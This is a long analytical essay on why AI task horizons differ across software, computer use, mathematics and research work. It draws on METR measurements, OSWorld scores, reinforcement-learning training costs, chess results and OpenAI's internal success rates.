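Up to that point, length hardly affected success. Every task in the 90- to 137-minute group is at least twice as long as every task in the shortest group, yet Claude Opus 4.7's odds of success were only 1.25 times lower. METR considers a horizon meaningful only if the odds fall by at least a factor of 1.28 each time task length doubles. The typical tasks in the two groups are probably two doublings apart. If so, three of the four models in the breakdown would be below METR's limit over this range.

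Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, so a few lucky completions could hide a real decline. Still, for OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people between roughly half an hour and two hours, human time is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete the task, so a single horizon figure is less precise over that range than it appears.

### Flat stretches in software

In software, human time also says little about difficulty for AI over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each METR task's difficulty for AI from the systems' results and compared it with human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

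The flat stretch mainly affects systems from the GPT-4 era. For some of the six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes on METR's measure, the new estimate was outside METR's 95% confidence interval. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch does not explain the recent software horizons of many hours.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) also inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using an earlier set of 170 METR tasks. They found a simpler relation, in which difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, or about 15 doublings, and a line can fit that range well even if difficulty doesn't rise over the four doublings between 2 and 30 minutes.

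Liu and colleagues then used their line to predict human times on other benchmarks from AI results alone. They report that the predictions agreed well for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Both are close to METR's own field.

The same method would have given badly wrong estimates for OSWorld in spring 2025. The best system failed slightly more than half of the tasks that take a person two minutes, and leading models failed about as often on software tasks that take a person nearly two hours. A conversion based on software would therefore have predicted that a two-minute task, such as duplicating two slides, takes a person well over an hour. If the systems are equally able in both fields, the size of that error is the difference in difficulty per human minute between OSWorld and software tasks.

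### Does the flat stretch carry over to computer use?

It matters whether computer use has the same flat stretch as software, where difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, because computer-use horizons have spent the past two years in or near that range. Suppose it does. In March 2025, the computer-use horizon was about 2 minutes and the software horizon was about 100, but the real difference in ability would have been less than two doublings, from 30 to 100 minutes. In mid-2026, the horizons were about 20 minutes and 16 hours, and the real difference would have been five doublings, from 30 minutes to 16 hours. Computer use would have fallen far behind while the ratio between the horizons stayed near 50.

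The OSWorld results give little support to this scenario. Leading agents complete 79 to 83% of the original tasks, which take about two minutes, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 complete only 20 to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take under 45 minutes. If length made no difference between 2 and 30 minutes, and the tasks were otherwise alike, the success rates should be similar.

But the tasks differ in more than length. XLANG Lab deliberately chose tasks with hidden information, moving screens and conflicting instructions, which may explain the drop better than the extra minutes do. Fitting Nguyen and Fithian's kind of curve to computer-use tasks of all lengths from one source would settle this, but nobody has done so yet. On present evidence, computer use may also have a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely changes, but at about half an hour to two hours, where software difficulty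 rises steadily.

The relation between human time and AI success need not have the same shape in every field. METR found that the length of a video poorly predicts how hard questions about it are. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. They also suggest that the best measure of difficulty in robotics may be something other than human time.

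### The part of the gap that no correction removes

Measurement errors cannot explain a gap this large, even if they all inflate it. If we assume that a tenth of OSWorld's tasks were impossible, and keep METR's correction for human failures, which already favours computer use, the computer-use horizon for spring 2025 is about 2.3 minutes. Shortening the software horizon of 100 minutes by a factor of 2.3, the systematic timing error that ErnestScribbler considered, gives 43 minutes, which is still 19 times as long.

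Under the same assumptions, the difference is smaller in 2026. A line through Claude Opus 4.8's two OSWorld scores gives a horizon of about 28 minutes. The assumptions reduce Claude Opus 4.6's software horizon from 12 hours to a little over 5, which is 11 times as long. If its horizon before this reduction were 5 hours, the lower end of its confidence interval, the difference would be nearly fivefold.

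The 2025 figure would fall to a similar level only under an unequal standard, with AI compared to the best programmers in software but to average office workers in computer use. Naam suggests that specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Applying a tenfold difference to software alone would cut the 2025 software horizon to 10 minutes, about four times the computer-use horizon.

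The remaining difference of tenfold or more matters for estimating how much human work AI can take over, whatever its cause. Leading agents complete software tasks that take a person many hours, but they fail at much shorter computer-use tasks. The part of the difference that comes from measuring difficulty in human time also counts, because employers pay for people's time regardless of how difficult the work is for a machine.

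Some or all of the difference may come from how quickly people see, point and keep track of what is on a screen, so AI systems are not necessarily ten or fifty times less able at computer use. The scores depend only on A divided by d, so they cannot be used to work out how large that share is. Researchers can use training to raise A in one field while leaving it almost unchanged in another. They can also vary, one at a time, the features of a task that make d large, such as moving screens or missing information. Both kinds of experiment can show why a minute of computer use is so much harder for a machine than a minute of mathematics.

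## Do checkable answers and reinforcement learning explain the lead of mathematics?

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards seems to explain part of mathematics' large lead over computer use. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model shifts towards those that scored well. Training on mathematics takes unusually few resources, and computer-use scores rose quickly once laboratories worked on them. But language models remain weak at chess and their computer-use horizons are still short, even though programs can also check success in chess and on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld.

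### One training step on a mathematics problem

How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both, so removing them from each group leaves 27 + 14 = 41.

To train on this problem, a model writes, say, 16 solutions. It picks each word partly at random, so the solutions differ. Some reach 41, some remove the six shared numbers only once and get 47, and some forget to remove them and get 53. A short program reads each final answer and gives a score of 1 for 41 and 0 for anything else. The next step compares each score with the average of the group:

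Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the score of solution i, G is the number of solutions, and Aᵢ is the solution's advantage. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in the right solutions slightly more probable and those in the wrong ones slightly less probable. A limit on the size of each change keeps one lucky group from having too much influence. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to train computer-use agents. Other versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the scores.

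Nobody has to write a model solution, because the program checks only the final answer. The weakness is that a solution gets full credit even if it reaches 41 through two errors that cancel out.

The model learns from a group of 16 solutions only if their scores differ. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. In a text-only training run in *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026), this happened to 18 of the 60 groups in an average update. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both right and wrong solutions is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That chance is 81% if the model solves the problem one time in ten, 15% if it does so one time in a hundred, and less than 2% if it does so one time in a thousand.

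This kind of training therefore extends a model's ability from problems it can already solve occasionally, and it needs a steady supply of problems that are slightly too hard. Mathematics has plenty of them, because school exercises, regional contests and olympiads cover almost every level of difficulty and come with answers.

### What an attempt costs

The statement of a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs. There is nothing to install, reset or wait for, and the model can write many solutions at once on the same processors. In the text-only run, a model with 3 billion parameters generated all the attempts for one update in 19.2 seconds, less than 5% of the 427 seconds the whole update took. The full run of 200 updates took about a day.

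Each attempt at a desktop task needs a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and programs. The training system restores the machine to the task's starting state and sends the model a screenshot. The model chooses an action, the machine carries it out, and the model gets a new screenshot, until the model stops or runs out of steps. Only then can a program check the result. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,923 successful attempts with about 235,000 steps, an average of 48 per attempt. The steps within an attempt cannot run in parallel, because each screenshot depends on the action before it.

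Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of the machine time this training takes. Each update of their model used 2,048 attempts, 16 at each of 128 tasks. The attempts ran on a pool of 2,000 virtual machines, and 1,000 updates took about five days. The researchers launched up to 20 attempts per task to get 16 valid ones, and more than three quarters of the machines were busy on average. An attempt therefore occupied a machine for roughly four to five minutes.

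| Training run | Processors | Time | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, 35-billion-parameter model | 192 | 5 days | 23,040 |
| Computer use, 397-billion-parameter model | 512 | 5 days | 61,440 |

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives the same figures for a 397-billion-parameter model. This is hardly independent confirmation, because Alibaba's Qwen team also worked on *CUA-Gym* and the set-up looks nearly identical. In *CUA-Master* (2026), a run with a smaller model used 128 processors and up to 512 attempts per batch.

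The difference in total cost between these runs and the text-only run is hard to interpret, since the models and the number of attempts differ. The share of the work that went to generating attempts is more informative. It was a small part of each update in the text-only run. In the computer-use runs, according to Wang and colleagues, generating attempts took up most of each update, and the processors that update the model were comparatively idle while they waited for attempts to finish.

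Longer tasks slow training further. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes to do a task from OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. If each attempt took 40 minutes, the five-day run would take about six weeks on the same number of machines. Developers could shorten the run by renting more machines, but each attempt would still use eight to ten times as much machine time.

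Some of this cost, however, comes from wasteful software. Most training systems start a fresh copy of every program for every attempt. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a system in which attempts share the running programs and keep only their files and settings separate. It completed attempts up to 6.2 times as fast and cut the memory needed for each environment by a factor of 9.2. In *OSGym* (2025), 1,024 desktop copies produced 1,420 attempts per minute on cloud machines that cost 43 dollars to rent.

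RL can also shorten attempts. Wang and colleagues' agents started with about one action per turn and learned to take 1.4 to 1.9, for example by typing text and pressing Enter without looking at the screen in between. This shortened their attempts by 33 to 45% without lowering their success rate.

### What a new task costs

Cheap machines help only if there are tasks to practise on. *OSGym* ran 1,024 desktops but had just 244 tasks, which the researchers had prepared by hand.

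A new mathematics problem needs a statement and an answer, while a new desktop task needs an instruction, a computer in the right starting state, and a program that checks for success. For example, if the task is to move all unassigned bugs from the current work period into the backlog of a project-management website, someone has to build a copy of the website, fill it with assigned and unassigned bugs, and write a program that checks whether exactly the right ones moved. According to Wang and colleagues, an expert needs hours to create one such task, so collections of computer-use tasks for RL have been orders of magnitude smaller than those for mathematics and software.

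AI agents did this work. One agent built the starting state and a correctly finished state. Another wrote the scoring program from the task description, without seeing how the first agent built the two states, so that the program would test the task instead of repeating the construction. The agents revised their work until the program could tell the two states apart. This produced 32,112 tasks on 16 desktop programs and 94 imitation websites.

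Training on about 11,000 of the tasks raised the smaller model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, and the larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. Runs with fewer tasks levelled off at lower scores. The larger model's score on WebArena, whose websites were not among the imitations, rose only from 54% to 56%.

At METR's default slope of 0.6, these gains lengthen the horizon on OSWorld by factors of about 1.4 and 1.7. A fiftyfold gap amounts to between five and six doublings, and neither run achieved one. The runs were small by the standards of a leading laboratory, and Wang and colleagues did each of the largest ones only once, so the gains are uncertain. The runs still show that the training method used in mathematics works in computer use when someone supplies the tasks.

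The scoring programs are less reliable than an answer key because they check only the final state of the computer. They can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. A cheaper alternative is to have another AI model judge the attempt, as Shi and colleagues did to select attempts for their agent to imitate. Such judges can score almost any task, but Wang and colleagues warn that the judges' errors destabilise RL.

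### Chess

The usual explanation for the lead of mathematics is that it has three advantages: a program can check whether an answer is right, attempts cost little money, and AI labs have put much effort into the field. Chess helps to separate these advantages because it has the first two. The rules determine the result of every game, and a computer can play against itself as often as its owner can afford.

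Chess shows that a perfect check on results is not enough for rapid progress. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), chess programs reached the level of a human beginner immediately but needed about 49 more years to become superhuman. The check was equally good throughout, and the programs improved because of faster computers and better search methods.

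Go is as easy to check and simulate as chess, but computers surpassed the best human players at Go only in 2016, 19 years after they did so at chess. METR attributes the delay to Go's much larger number of possible positions. So even when two games are equally easy to check, computers can master one much later because it is harder.

The early chess programs searched through possible moves and did not learn from their own games, so they are evidence about checkability, not RL. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a better case for RL. It started from random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. METR cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have horizons of years. Evidently, good checks, attempts that use few resources, and enough effort can produce a very long horizon in one narrow field.

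Language models have not repeated this success. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on language models trained on chess with RL. A separate network that had learned chess rated each move, so a decent move earned partial credit even if it was not the best. This often worked better than a right-or-wrong score, but all the models stopped improving far below expert level. The researchers found evidence that the models had learned too little about chess before RL began, and that RL alone may not make up for it.

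This fits the arithmetic of mixed groups, because RL can strengthen a good line of thought only if the model sometimes produces one. A model that has read millions of worked solutions will occasionally solve a hard mathematics problem, whereas a model with a poor grasp of chess may almost never find the idea behind a strong move. AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, but it played far more games and searched ahead before each move.

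In March 2026, *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* still described RL with verifiable rewards as unproven for language models in chess, but it cites Hwang and colleagues for this and so adds little evidence. These experiments were also academic, and no leading laboratory is known to have trained a language model on chess with effort comparable to what it puts into mathematics. The chess results therefore show that checkable answers and easily repeated attempts are not enough for a language model at modest scale, but leave open how far a large effort would get.

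Software is a useful case for judging how much the time and computing power needed per attempt matter. A coding agent works in an environment with files and tools, and a set of tests may take minutes to run, so its attempts need more of both than attempts at contest problems. Yet in 2025 METR estimated horizons of similar length for software and mathematics. The human times for contest problems are uncertain enough to hide a severalfold lead for mathematics, but a fiftyfold lead is unlikely. Needing less time and computing power per attempt may help explain why the mathematics horizon doubled slightly more often.

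### OSWorld's scores as laboratories turned to computer use

Programs also score OSWorld, yet the best horizon on it in spring 2025 was still only one to two minutes. But checks for a benchmark's 361 tasks are of limited use for training. Developers need thousands of other tasks with their own checks, and a reason to pay for them. Scores since then give some idea of what happened once developers had that reason.

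Anthropic (2026) reported that its Sonnet models' scores on OSWorld rose from under 15% in late 2024, when it first released computer use, to 72.5% in February 2026. It gave these figures when announcing its purchase of Vercept, a company that worked on how AI systems see and operate ordinary software.

OpenAI made a similar advance in a single step. GPT-5.2 scored 47.3% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, slightly above the human score of 72.4%. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general model with computer use built in. OpenAI had previously offered the feature only in ChatGPT's agent mode, where it was unreliable and few people used it.

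| Model | Score | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, late 2024 | under 15% | under 16 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | 1.8 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 6 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 13 minutes |

The horizons are calculated assuming two-minute tasks and a slope of 0.6. The score for Claude Opus 5, from *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), is almost the same as that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

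On these figures, the horizon of Anthropic's Sonnet models grew more than twentyfold in about 16 months. It doubled roughly every three and a half months, or every seven months if the slope is really 1.2. Some of the growth may come from revisions to the benchmark. Even so, growth this fast suggests that current methods can master short computer-use tasks.

It is harder to say how much of the rise came from focus. The models were also getting better at reasoning, programming and following instructions, all of which help a model use a desktop. The jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 seems to come from the decision to build computer use into the main model, but OpenAI improved the model's vision at the same time. A clean comparison would need a version of each model without the computer-use training, and neither company has published one.

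Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closer to one, because they tested the same models before and after training on computer-use tasks. Their larger model gained 0.8 doublings, while the Sonnet models gained at least 4.5. A leading laboratory can train on many more tasks and attempts, so focus may account for a larger share of its progress than this suggests. But the experiment provides no evidence that focus accounts for all of it.

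Laboratories' focus on computer use has also not closed the gap with software, which they were working hard on during the same period. In mid-2026, the horizon for software was still about 50 times as long as the one for computer use. That unchanged ratio is consistent with either a late start in computer use or a permanent difference in difficulty.

Later data may distinguish the two accounts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that software horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because RL compute can grow much faster than total compute only while it is a small part of the total. If computer use is behind only because it started later, its horizons should keep growing quickly for a while after software slows down, and the ratio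 between the two should shrink. This test is not yet possible, because the software results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 still showed exponential growth in some capabilities.

Few mathematics tests with known answers are still hard for the best AI models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check.

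### Written reasoning as a rival explanation

Mathematics also lets a model work through intermediate steps in writing before it gives an answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it writes. If it had to answer the counting problem immediately, it would have to find all three counts and combine them at once. By writing down 33, 20 and 6, it can use each result in the next step. If it finds a mistake in an earlier line, it can start again without penalty, because only the final answer counts.

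A computer-use agent can also write out its reasoning before each click, but this helps it less. It cannot work out by reasoning which folder contains a receipt, so it has to open the folders and look. If it notices a mistake two steps after sending an e-mail, it cannot take the e-mail back.

In mathematics, the effect of written reasoning is hard to separate from that of RL. Written reasoning lets a model turn more computation into better answers, and RL teaches it to do this well. If solutions that check their own work reach the right answer more often, RL makes checking more common. Wang and colleagues mention that habits such as verification and self-reflection emerged from RL on reasoning tasks without anyone asking for them.

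Chess partly tests whether written reasoning is the main advantage, since a model can write at length before a move. If written reasoning were the main advantage, chess should benefit about as much as mathematics. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) studied a chess model that reasons internally instead of in words. The model's accuracy levelled off under RL, as had the accuracy of the models in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, which reasoned in words. RL still reduced illegal moves and eliminated false claims of checkmate. The two projects used different models, so they cannot show that words make no difference, but they suggest that written reasoning gives little help to a model that doesn't understand the position.

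*CUA-Gym* instructed its agents to describe each action in one short sentence and then carry it out. Even with so little visible reasoning, the larger model scored 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as the 72.9% that Wang and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Long written reasoning is evidently unnecessary for most desktop tasks that take a person two minutes. It may matter more on OSWorld 2.0, where an agent has to compare documents and keep track of conditions for an hour or more.

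Written reasoning also doesn't explain why software is so far ahead of computer use. Coding agents have to open files to learn what is in them and act many times before they finish, yet their horizon is many hours long. They do have the advantage of working almost entirely in text, and they can usually test a change and undo it if it fails.

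## Why do horizons also differ widely within software and research work?

Software and research work offer something close to a controlled comparison, because the same models use the same text interface yet do far better on some tasks than on others. Differences in vision or mouse control can't explain that gap. The tasks differ in whether a program can check the result, how much they depend on knowledge of a particular organisation, and how clearly the goal is stated. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress was easy to verify, AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

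METR's examples of tasks that are easy to verify are rewriting an existing program, finding security holes and making code faster. In each, the agent can check its work as it goes, by comparing the new program with the old one, trying an attack on the security hole or timing the code. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of writing a piece of code correctly on each independent attempt. If a test can recognise the correct version, five attempts give it an 83% chance of success (1 − 0.7⁵). Without the test, it has to pick one version, so its chance stays near 30%. A reliable check therefore helps the agent during the task as well as in reinforcement learning (RL).

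### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues expanded METR's measurements to include tasks that offer no such check. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

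The evaluation task requires both judgment and knowledge specific to METR. A new evaluation is useful to METR only if it measures something that existing tests miss, at a price METR can afford. METR's staff know which ideas they have already tried, but a model may not. A philosophical argument can be scored from its text alone, in few steps and without tools, so the models' shortfall there is better evidence that their judgment itself is weak. That evidence is not conclusive, because people may share unstated standards for a good argument. If philosophers supplied the reference scores, another philosopher would have an advantage in matching them.

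The evaluation task cannot yield a task horizon because there were no successes. Occasional success is still possible. If METR's staff had scored 20 designs, a model that produced a useful one 14% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of failing every time. The result would be more informative if it were compared with the success rate of people given the same instructions and time, since most first ideas for an evaluation are probably bad.

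METR is cautious about its measurements. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report describes the relevant capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

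OpenAI's researchers see a similar weakness in their daily work, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They consider themselves better than AI at choosing research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Staff working on safety and the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some colleagues working on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Researchers are not neutral judges of whether AI could replace them, but one who claimed better judgment also doubted that the advantage would last long.

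### When people review code that passes its tests

Code allows a more precise comparison, because the same work can be checked by both automated tests and human reviewers. In a small study published in August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the project. Common problems were missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix code that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

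METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a further study of how success on SWE-bench Verified carries over to real work. A short news summary, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), reports that human maintainers reject half of passing solutions because of poor code quality and broken project conventions. Maintainers also reject some human-written code, so not all of these rejections reflect a weakness of AI.

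Halving a success rate can shorten a horizon by much more than half. If a model passes the tests on 80% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those solutions, its success rate falls to 40% and its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 2:3. At METR's default slope of 0.6, that drop equals three doublings of task length, so the horizon becomes eight times shorter. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, success could never exceed 50%, and there would be no 50% horizon. They probably reject a smaller share of very short fixes, which contain less to object to.

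Code that a maintainer rejects can still be valuable. METR estimated in August 2025 that a developer who started from the agent's passing code would save about two thirds of the working time. When horizons are calculated, that attempt counts as a complete failure under human review and a complete success under automatic tests.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues had already looked for signs that METR's tasks were too tidy. They listed 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each of their longer software and research tasks had. Agents did worse on messy tasks than their length would predict. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower.

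The average METR task had only 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. If the same penalty per feature applied outside the tested range, going from three features to nine would lower the success rate by nearly 50 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it does, but METR's tasks are clearly tidy by comparison.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Programs score every METR task, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

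Agents were worse at the messier half of METR's tasks, but they improved there about as quickly as on the tidier half. If real work follows the same pattern, horizons there are shorter than the ones METR measured but grow at a similar rate. Testing this requires success rates from real work over several months, some of which OpenAI has published.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it obtains these rates by having an AI system review researchers' coding-agent sessions and classify whether each task succeeded. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. These task lengths are estimates, unlike most of the human times in METR's suite. Excluding uncertain outcomes could also distort the rates, since it is often hard to tell whether open-ended work has succeeded.

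The September results included tasks that researchers had helped with. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI reported how often agents completed tasks on their own. The horizons in this table come from drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month, taking each task's length to be the geometric mean of its range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

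| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Rough 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Rough 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than the four months on METR's original plot. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. It grew less because the agents improved more on the longer tasks, which lowered the slope from about 0.69 to 0.46. The 80% values are much less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest task in the table.

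These figures may understate how much the agents improved, because researchers may have given them harder work as the models got better. OpenAI warns that the mix of delegated tasks can affect the rates.

### Naam's comparison with METR's suite

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He puts the horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's suite are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

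Naam's 16-minute horizon is longer than the one OpenAI reports because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He says these adjustments barely affect his conclusions. If so, these problems explain only a small part of the gap.

Google released its success rates with its Gemini Argon model for only one period, so they can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, a leading developer of coding agents, because it has published nothing as detailed.

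The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate. Among models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Naam uses this rule to extend METR's trend to newer models. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's, but the longest he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

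| Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| about 9 hours at 80% (extrapolated) | 16 minutes, OpenAI | 33 |
| about 6 hours at 80% (extrapolated) | 9 minutes, Google | 41 |
| 4 hours at 80% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 16 minutes, OpenAI | 15 |
| 4 hours at 80% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 9 minutes, Google | 27 |
| 30 to 40 hours at 50% (Todd's estimate) | 2 hours 13 minutes, OpenAI | 14 to 18 |

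Every row still shows a gap of more than tenfold, so Naam's main point does not depend on the extrapolation. His claim about growth is weaker. On the rough figures above, OpenAI's internal horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend at 50% success but much more slowly at 80%, although both horizons come from the same four success rates.

Naam attributes the gap partly to how tidy program-scorable tasks are, a bias that METR also acknowledges. Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that a benchmark could fully avoid overestimating real performance only if its tasks were more realistic than those AI companies use in training, which he considers hard to achieve.

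### Newcomers and insiders

Part of the gap may come from timing different people. METR's contractors had never seen the projects they worked on. Suppose a fix takes a newcomer five hours, including four and a half spent reading unfamiliar code. The programmer who wrote the code needs only the remaining half hour. If this is the longest fix an agent can manage, the same agent has a horizon of five hours based on the newcomer's time and half an hour based on the original programmer's.

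Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve the same issues in METR's own code. Naam allows up to tenfold for this effect. Dividing his ratios of 33 and 41 by ten still leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold, while dividing them by 18 leaves gaps of only about twofold. But METR's comparison covered a handful of issues in one organisation's code, and experience should matter less on tasks with little existing code to learn.

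The comparison also depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. If it estimates how long one of OpenAI's own researchers would need, OpenAI's horizons are based on insiders' times and METR's on newcomers' times. If it estimates a typical programmer's time, familiarity explains less of the difference between the two sets of horizons. Timing newcomers and insiders on the same sample of OpenAI's tasks would test this directly, but nobody has published such a test.

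Local knowledge also affects agents, which may fail because they do not know how a particular team works. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is not a major obstacle when agents can find the information. Its researchers say that coding agents are excellent at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems. Attendance has fallen at several teams' regular help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents also answered technical questions successfully 72% of the time, according to the Russian report.

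An agent can search documents, code and error messages much faster than a person. It has no such advantage with knowledge that exists only in people's heads, such as why a team abandoned an earlier approach or which unwritten rules its code follows. When the maintainers rejected working code for breaking conventions, the agent may not have known those conventions because they were unwritten.

### Success by type of work

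Checkable results don't seem to be the whole explanation for how well OpenAI's agents performed from August to October 2026. If they were, the agents should have done best at code, which they can run and test, and worst at explanation and analysis. The table combines figures from OpenAI, the Russian report and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

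| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

But the tasks may also differ in length. Writing a status update might take a person 15 minutes, and changing the software that runs a model might take a day. At the slope of 0.46 in OpenAI's October data, communication tasks would have to be about 18 times shorter than inference tasks for length alone to explain the difference between 69% and 25%. For research infrastructure, a fivefold difference would be enough. Both differences are plausible, so the table cannot refute the checkability explanation unless OpenAI also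 breaks down each type of work by length.

Failures are also easier to notice in code. A program that crashes has obviously failed, but a summary that leaves out an important result may satisfy its reader. TechRadar reports that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Some communication and analysis tasks counted as successes may therefore be failures that nobody has caught. Being able to check results can help an agent succeed more often, but it can also lower the agent's measured success rate because more failures are caught.

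Inference code is still a difficult case for the checkability explanation. OpenAI's agents succeed at writing it only a quarter of the time, even though inference software has to be fast and making code faster is one of METR's examples of work that agents do well because progress is easy to measure. Inference code also has to work with the rest of the company's systems, and a mistake may appear only when many people use the model at once, so a single speed test is a poor check of whether the code works.

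Within software, the time a task takes humans sometimes fails to predict whether a model will succeed. Kwa cites SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price had no correlation with a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why. Perhaps price is a poor guide to hours, or the expensive jobs took longer for reasons that did little to make them harder for a model.

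### A task with an automatic score and little progress

The NanoGPT speedrun appears to be another counterexample. In this public project, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run.

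GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains were random variation in training time, so even an automatic score needed careful checking. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR also calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement, and found values from $0 to $3,300.

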